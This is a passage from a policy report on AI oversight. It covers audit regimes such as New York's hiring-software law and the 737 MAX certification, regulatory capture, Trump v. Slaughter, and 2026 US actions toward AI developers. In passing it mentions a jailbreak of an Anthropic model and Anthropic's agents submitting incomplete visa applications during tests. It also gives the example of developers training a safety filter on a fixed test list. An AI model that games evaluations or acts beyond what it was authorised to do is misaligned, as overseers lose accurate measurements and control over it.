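Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, studied companies in 55 countries that used PCAOB-registered auditors but weren't listed in the United States. Their audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the auditors, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. The auditors seem to have changed how they worked in general, rather than just tidying the files inspectors might read.

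Together, these studies support giving a dedicated public body the job of inspecting private auditors. They suggest that inspections can improve audits even when companies choose and pay the auditor, but they don't suggest that inspections remove the conflict of interest. For AI, such a body would have to recognise a bad audit without the detailed professional standards that PCAOB inspectors can use.

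The studies also compare private auditors only with each other, so they can't show whether the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act would do better or worse than the government evaluators in the SAFE AI draft.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has already tried requiring AI audits, although only for employers that use AI. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the city's Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

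New York City's law covers software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment in hiring and promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the audit can't be more than a year old, and the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

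The audit required by Local Law 144 mainly calculates impact ratios. If a program selects 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, but not proof. The employer has to publish the ratio but can keep using the program.

Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use the same program, and only one might need an audit.

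For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The 95% without audit reports didn't necessarily break the law, because some don't use such software and others had decided that the law didn't cover theirs. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law.

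The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Hiding a bad result can make financial sense for an employer, because one continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost far more. In Gujarat, auditors sent their reports to the regulator as well as the plant. New York, by contrast, has no central registry of audits, so an employer that hides a bad one is hard to catch.

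Auditors can also struggle to get the information they need. Most employers rent their hiring software, and the law puts no duties on the companies that build it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but it isn't clear that this made its hiring fairer.

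### What the state comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review calling New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department.

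The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department also hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These findings weaken the case that existing agencies can handle AI if they share expertise. In New York, the enforcement agency didn't ask the technology office for help. But the findings don't show that a new agency would have done better, because it would have had to enforce the same vague law.

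The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It said it would route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper expects tougher enforcement, though the firm advises employers on complying with AI laws and so benefits if they take the risk seriously. The department's promises still leave employers free to decide whether the law covers them, and they don't set a ratio that a tool has to meet.

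### Boeing and the 737 MAX

New York's department checked too little of the auditors' work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a different problem with Boeing's 737 MAX. The agency let the company's own employees do much of the checking.

The FAA has to certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it. Under a programme that Congress required, it delegated some of this work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, checked the company's planes on the FAA's behalf. This gave the FAA help from people who knew the aircraft well, but it also meant that someone who found a problem might have to report their own employer to the government.

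The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed repeated and serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA. Its Democratic majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't a neutral source, but the findings are specific.

In 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing but didn't pass them on to the FAA, according to Business Jet Traveler. The concerns didn't lead to adequate design changes. The hospital developer's tester could easily end up in the same position if the government asked her to certify the model while her manager decided whether to promote her.

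Delegation was only part of the problem. The FAA's own technical experts raised safety concerns, and its managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). More independent inspectors wouldn't have helped much if the same managers had ignored them too.

The plane had also passed certification. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that it was "compliant and not safe", and no audit against the existing rules would have solved that problem. The crashes show that an agency with experts and the power to ground a plane can still depend too much on the company it oversees. That doesn't mean delegation usually fails, since manufacturers' employees had helped to certify many other aircraft that flew safely for decades.

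### Conditions for an audit to work

The cases suggest five conditions. The table describes Gujarat after the reform.

| Condition | Gujarat | US company accounts | New York hiring software | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable criteria | Legal limit for each pollutant | Detailed accounting rules | Ratios to publish, but no pass mark | Detailed rules that an unsafe plane could meet |
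| Access | Auditor takes samples at the plant | Auditor sees the company's books | Software maker may hold the data | Full for Boeing's staff, but they didn't tell the FAA everything |
| Independent selection and payment | Yes | No | No | No, the checkers were employees |
| Checks on the auditor | 20% of readings repeated | Inspections by the PCAOB | 32 published audits reviewed, poorly | FAA supervision, which missed warnings |
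| A body that acts on findings | Yes, mostly against the worst polluters | Yes | Rarely | FAA had the power but overruled its experts |

Company audits improved even though companies still chose their auditors, so an audit doesn't need to meet all five conditions to be useful. Checks on the auditor may partly make up for letting companies choose, but nothing seems to make up for having nobody to act on the findings. Honest audits in Gujarat reduced pollution mainly at plants that expected punishment, and the audits that New York's employers published didn't require anyone to act.

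Measurable criteria also have a drawback, because companies aim for whatever the auditor measures. A rule that a filter must stop 99% of a fixed list of hacking requests is easy to check, but a developer could train the filter on that list and leave it weak against requests that aren't on it. The regulator would have to keep part of the list secret and change it often.

### Whether audits can replace an agency

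These cases give little support to the hope, held by some supporters of private auditing, that it can do the work of a regulator. In Gujarat, the court turned to private auditors because government inspections had failed, and the audits failed too until someone other than the plants assigned the auditors, paid them and checked their work. Even then, the auditors needed a regulator to punish the plants. Private auditors of American companies needed a dedicated body to inspect them.

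Customers, investors or insurers might act on an audit even if the government doesn't. For example, a hospital group could refuse to buy from a frontier developer that failed one. New York's law was similarly supposed to let job seekers avoid biased employers, but trained students often couldn't find the audit reports, and none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. A large business customer would do better than a job seeker, but it would have little reason to worry about harm to people who aren't its customers.

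Even a good agency is still likely to need outside audits if it oversees thousands of businesses. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and couldn't have measured each of them three times a year. The FAA had only a few large manufacturers to certify, but it still delegated work to them, partly because each aircraft took so much expert labour.

The claim is more plausible for frontier AI, where an agency with enough engineers could test the few leading developers' models itself. Someone else would still need to repeat some of the agency's work. New York's comptroller did this for the hiring law, but published the results almost two and a half years after the city began enforcing it.

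## Whether an overseer can stay independent of government and industry

An AI overseer can lose its independence to the companies it oversees, which is called regulatory capture, or to politicians in power who direct it for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the hospital case, a politically directed regulator might block the model because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president, or approve it because he had donated to the president's campaign. It is hard to guard against both, because a president's power to fire captured regulators can also be used against honest ones.

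### How companies capture regulators

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly works for their benefit. Governments can keep out an industry's competitors or fix its prices, and the industry can give politicians votes and money in return. Stigler pointed out that the American airline regulator hadn't let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

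The public loses fights over safety rules because its losses are spread thinly. Suppose a weak rule saves five developers $1 billion in total and costs 300 million people $20 each. The public loses $6 billion, six times what the developers gain. But each developer gains $200 million, enough to hire many lobbyists, while hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $20.

Stigler's theory suggests that established developers would welcome licensing, because smaller rivals would struggle to afford it. OpenAI's support for licences in 2023 fits this, but a company that sincerely thought its products were dangerous might have taken the same position.

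Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people diagnose capture too easily, often just because an industry likes a rule. They want evidence that the industry deliberately moved policy away from the public interest and towards its own. They also distinguish weak capture, in which regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, so only strong capture is a good reason not to have a regulator.

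Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts for a 2024 study of capture in AI policy. The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, which is nearly the opposite of Stigler's airline example. The channel of influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems officials consider. Others included lobbying, funding academic research, controlling information, and the prestige that makes officials defer to people from leading companies. The interviews show how insiders think influence works but don't measure how much it changed any policy.

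### Who can fire a regulator

For most of the last century, Congress protected some American agencies from political direction by making their leaders hard to fire. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. When President Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner without giving any of these reasons, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-judicial" and "quasi-legislative", so its members did not have to answer to the president.

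The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the FTC's for-cause removal provision is "contrary to the separation of powers enshrined in the Constitution". It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

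The Supreme Court majority noted that the FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies itself, and sues them in federal court. The majority considered all three to be executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, and concluded that he must be able to fire the people who use them.

The president could almost certainly fire the members of a new AI commission at will if it set binding standards and ordered developers to withhold models, because its powers would be much like those of the agencies affected by the Supreme Court's ruling on removal protections. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling almost certainly ends protection for the leaders of the federal energy commission, one of the templates for Ro Khanna's proposed AI regulator.

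Congress can't solve this by writing protection against removal into the new commission's statute. In earlier cases, the Court struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the law in force. An AI commission could therefore lose its independence but keep all its powers. Congress could specify that the powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection, but then a single lawsuit might end federal oversight of AI developers.

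The Court didn't, however, define the limits of executive power, and it repeated an older suggestion that powers of an "investigative and informative nature" may merely help Congress legislate. A body that investigated AI incidents and published its findings, but gave no orders, might therefore be allowed leaders whom the president can't remove at will. No court has tested that idea on an AI body.

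The Federal Reserve is also a special case, though accounts differ on how far its protection goes. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court upheld removal protection for its governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, while Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) says only that the Court refused to suspend an order reinstating a governor. Either way, the Court linked the Federal Reserve's position to the country's first national banks, and an AI commission has no comparable history.

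The majority believed its decision improved accountability, because voters know whom to blame for an agency's mistakes if the president controls it. It also argued that an agency that escapes the president's control often becomes more dependent on Congress instead.

This argument has some merit, but a presidential election is a very imprecise way to judge a decision about one AI model, particularly if voters never learn the reasons for it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, thought the majority was discarding nearly 150 years of practice. Gibson Dunn expects agency policy to change more from one president to the next. If that happens, an AI commission could write strict standards under one president and ignore them under the next.

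Congress may also find it hard to change its mind. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned that a president would probably veto any attempt to reduce the powers he had gained, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

The ruling weakens the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals less, because both put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could already fire. Their sponsors have to rely on other safeguards.

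### The June order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to selected partners. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), an earlier draft would have allowed up to 90 days. The final order made clear that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it too, but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

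The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, though it looks like capture. Proving capture would require evidence that the public needed the longer review and that the companies got it shortened. Akin Gump attributes the delay in signing the order to discussions inside the administration about balancing oversight with innovation.

Officials finished the rules for these reviews by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that weren't invited to the official briefing might not see the terms before they have to decide whether to take part.

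The administration had already gone well beyond voluntary review. About two weeks after the order, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify removing them for everyone. Once the controls took effect, Anthropic shut off public access worldwide because it couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign.

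Officials had a reasonable security argument for acting. Anthropic had itself held back its earlier Mythos model over cybersecurity risks, and if a jailbreak let strangers use similar abilities, a few weeks of delay could matter a lot. Congress hadn't given any agency the power to recall a dangerous model, so officials used a law designed for something else. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to the process, which it said should be transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

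The charge of arbitrariness is also strong. White House officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Two weeks later they settled for less. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and laboratories on 26 June, then lifted all the controls on 30 June, the day after the *Slaughter* decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider.

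Dean Ball, who had led the writing of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Four House members from both parties asked for the legal basis of the controls. A legal technology company sued, saying losing access threatened the survival of its business in Canada.

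The controls got results, since Anthropic said it had added a safeguard that blocked the jailbreak. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had stopped a serious threat or overreacted to a minor one. They also couldn't tell how much weight to give Amazon's warning. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and develops its own models, so it had reasons both to help the company and to hurt it.

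The same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners vetted by the White House. It hadn't planned to do this until the White House asked. After what had happened to Anthropic, a developer could reasonably doubt that such a request was optional.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. They promised to use independent auditors and to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page accord contained no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

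The Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates the government's work on AI and its dealings with AI companies. It answers to him and his chief of staff and has no statutory authority or budget. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; the Pentagon's technology chief; and the head of the federal personnel office.

Ferguson's position threatens his independence from both government and industry. Stan reports that he is leading an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic while helping to run a body meant to work with them. The president, who has just agreed a pact with both companies, can also dismiss him at will. There is no public evidence that this has affected the investigation, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it had.

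The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to make recommendations.

Those recommendations may be tougher than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), Clayton says Americans want to know that the government is policing AI companies. He also says the Force is considering mandatory incident reports, and he was thinking partly of news that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. But unlike a police officer, the Force has no laws to enforce so far, only the accord.

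On 3 December, the Force and the signatories agreed on a timetable, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. Minimum standards for internal controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by then to review compliance.

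These dates improve on an accord that had none, and anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But the White House statement, as CNA reports it, sets no penalty for missing a date and doesn't require anyone to act on what the auditors find. It also leaves each company to hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat.

### Safeguards and their costs

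Governments have several ways to protect an overseer, and most of them help more against one threat than the other.

| Safeguard | Threat it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Political direction | A poor leader may stay for years |
| Several commissioners | Both | Slow decisions or deadlock |
| A levy on developers | Political direction through the budget | Money comes from the companies under oversight |
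| Hiring rules | Capture; merit rules also limit political hiring | Fewer experts apply |
| Published reasons | Both | Staff time and possible leaks of dangerous details |
| Court review | Both, when the agency acts | Delay, and an advantage for those with good lawyers |
| Reports to the legislature | Both | Staff time and more pressure from legislators |

In the United States, *Slaughter* has greatly weakened the protection that fixed terms give officials. The Court read James Madison as having wanted a Treasury official to serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". Officials who want another term may still have to return to the Senate for reappointment, which gives senators a regular chance to question them. Fixed terms protect officials much more in countries where the law can still limit dismissal.

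With several commissioners, one person's bias matters less, and members who disagree can publish a dissent. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. If a five-seat AI commission needed four votes to act and no party could hold more than three seats, the president's party couldn't block a model on its own. But if the president fired the other members and didn't replace them, the commission couldn't act.

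The National Law Review notes that only two of the FTC's five seats are now filled, both by members of the president's party. A supermajority rule for an AI overseer would therefore protect developers from arbitrary orders better than the public from neglect.

A levy on AI developers keeps legislators from punishing an agency by cutting its budget, but it doesn't protect the agency from a president who controls its leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's separate income didn't prevent the administration from halting most of its work. A levy also makes an agency depend on a few companies. If five developers each paid $20 million towards a $100 million budget, losing one would remove a fifth of the money. But a compulsory levy is much safer than a voluntary fee, because a developer can't withhold it after a harsh report.

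Hiring rules can stop officials from owning shares in developers or joining one soon after leaving the agency. These rules reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but they are expensive for the people an agency most needs. An engineer who could earn $1 million a year at a developer might lose up to $2 million under a two-year ban. Rules that protect ordinary staff from being fired for political reasons would help against pressure from government, though the Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* may affect those rules too.

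The government would have helped developers in June by publishing its reasons. It could have stated the standard it was using and outlined the danger, and shown the details of the jailbreak only to a court or a congressional committee. Officials would have had to write the explanation quickly, and even a careful summary might have helped attackers. But Anthropic would have known what it had to fix, and other developers would have known what to avoid.

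Those reasons have some force because a judge can reject bad ones. But court review works much better against a regulator's action than its inaction. In *Slaughter*, the Court repeated that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue lawbreakers. A developer can sue a regulator that wrongly blocks its model, but a hospital would probably struggle to make a regulator investigate a model.

Reports to the legislature can expose neglect more easily. If an agency had to tell Congress every year how many dangerous models it had reviewed and what it had done about them, it would have trouble hiding inaction. Legislators might not respond, especially if they relied on the industry's donations, but reporting is still an inexpensive safeguard that remains available under *Slaughter*.

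### Whether many overseers are harder to capture

Supporters of integrated oversight argue that companies would struggle to capture several institutions at once. Suppose there are three overseers, each with an independent 30% chance of capture. If any one of them can block a dangerous model, a developer has to capture all three, and the chance of that is 2.7%. But if approval from any one is enough, the chance that at least one is captured is about 66%. Dividing oversight therefore protects against capture only if developers can't choose their overseer.

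Splitting oversight among several bodies may also leave each one weaker. Three small bodies that share the same pool of engineers could rely more on developers' information than one large agency would. If this raised each body's risk of capture to 60%, the chance that all three would be captured would be about 22%, not much lower than the 30% risk with a single agency.

Developers can also evade oversight shared among several regulators without capturing any of them. They can give each regulator only some of the facts, or say that a different regulator is responsible. A single agency is easier for lobbyists to target, but also easier for journalists and legislators to watch.

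Spreading oversight across agencies protects it much less from political direction if the same president can fire all their leaders. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably fire the leaders of most federal regulators, so giving AI oversight to five existing agencies would hardly make it more independent of the White House than giving it to one. The president fired the FTC's Democratic commissioners despite the agency's age and the law protecting its leaders.

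Private verifiers face these pressures too. They can lose clients if they are strict, and a government that licenses them can threaten their licences. Even unlicensed verifiers are subject to the law, and the FTC's investigation covers the non-profit tester METR as well as the developers. Nothing public suggests that the FTC is trying to intimidate METR, but a future administration could investigate a verifier whose findings embarrassed it. Putting a private board in charge, as in the FINRA-style proposal, would add some distance from the president, but the public supervisor above it would still answer to him.

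Spreading oversight across several bodies better protects its independence when different people can dismiss the overseers. Trump can't fire California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI less than two months after it signed the accord. Bonta is also a politician, but his voters and ambitions differ from the president's. Federal preemption could remove some of this protection by overriding state laws on frontier developers. The president can't fire foreign overseers either, but in September the White House cut off Britain's access to new models for 17 days just by asking two American companies.
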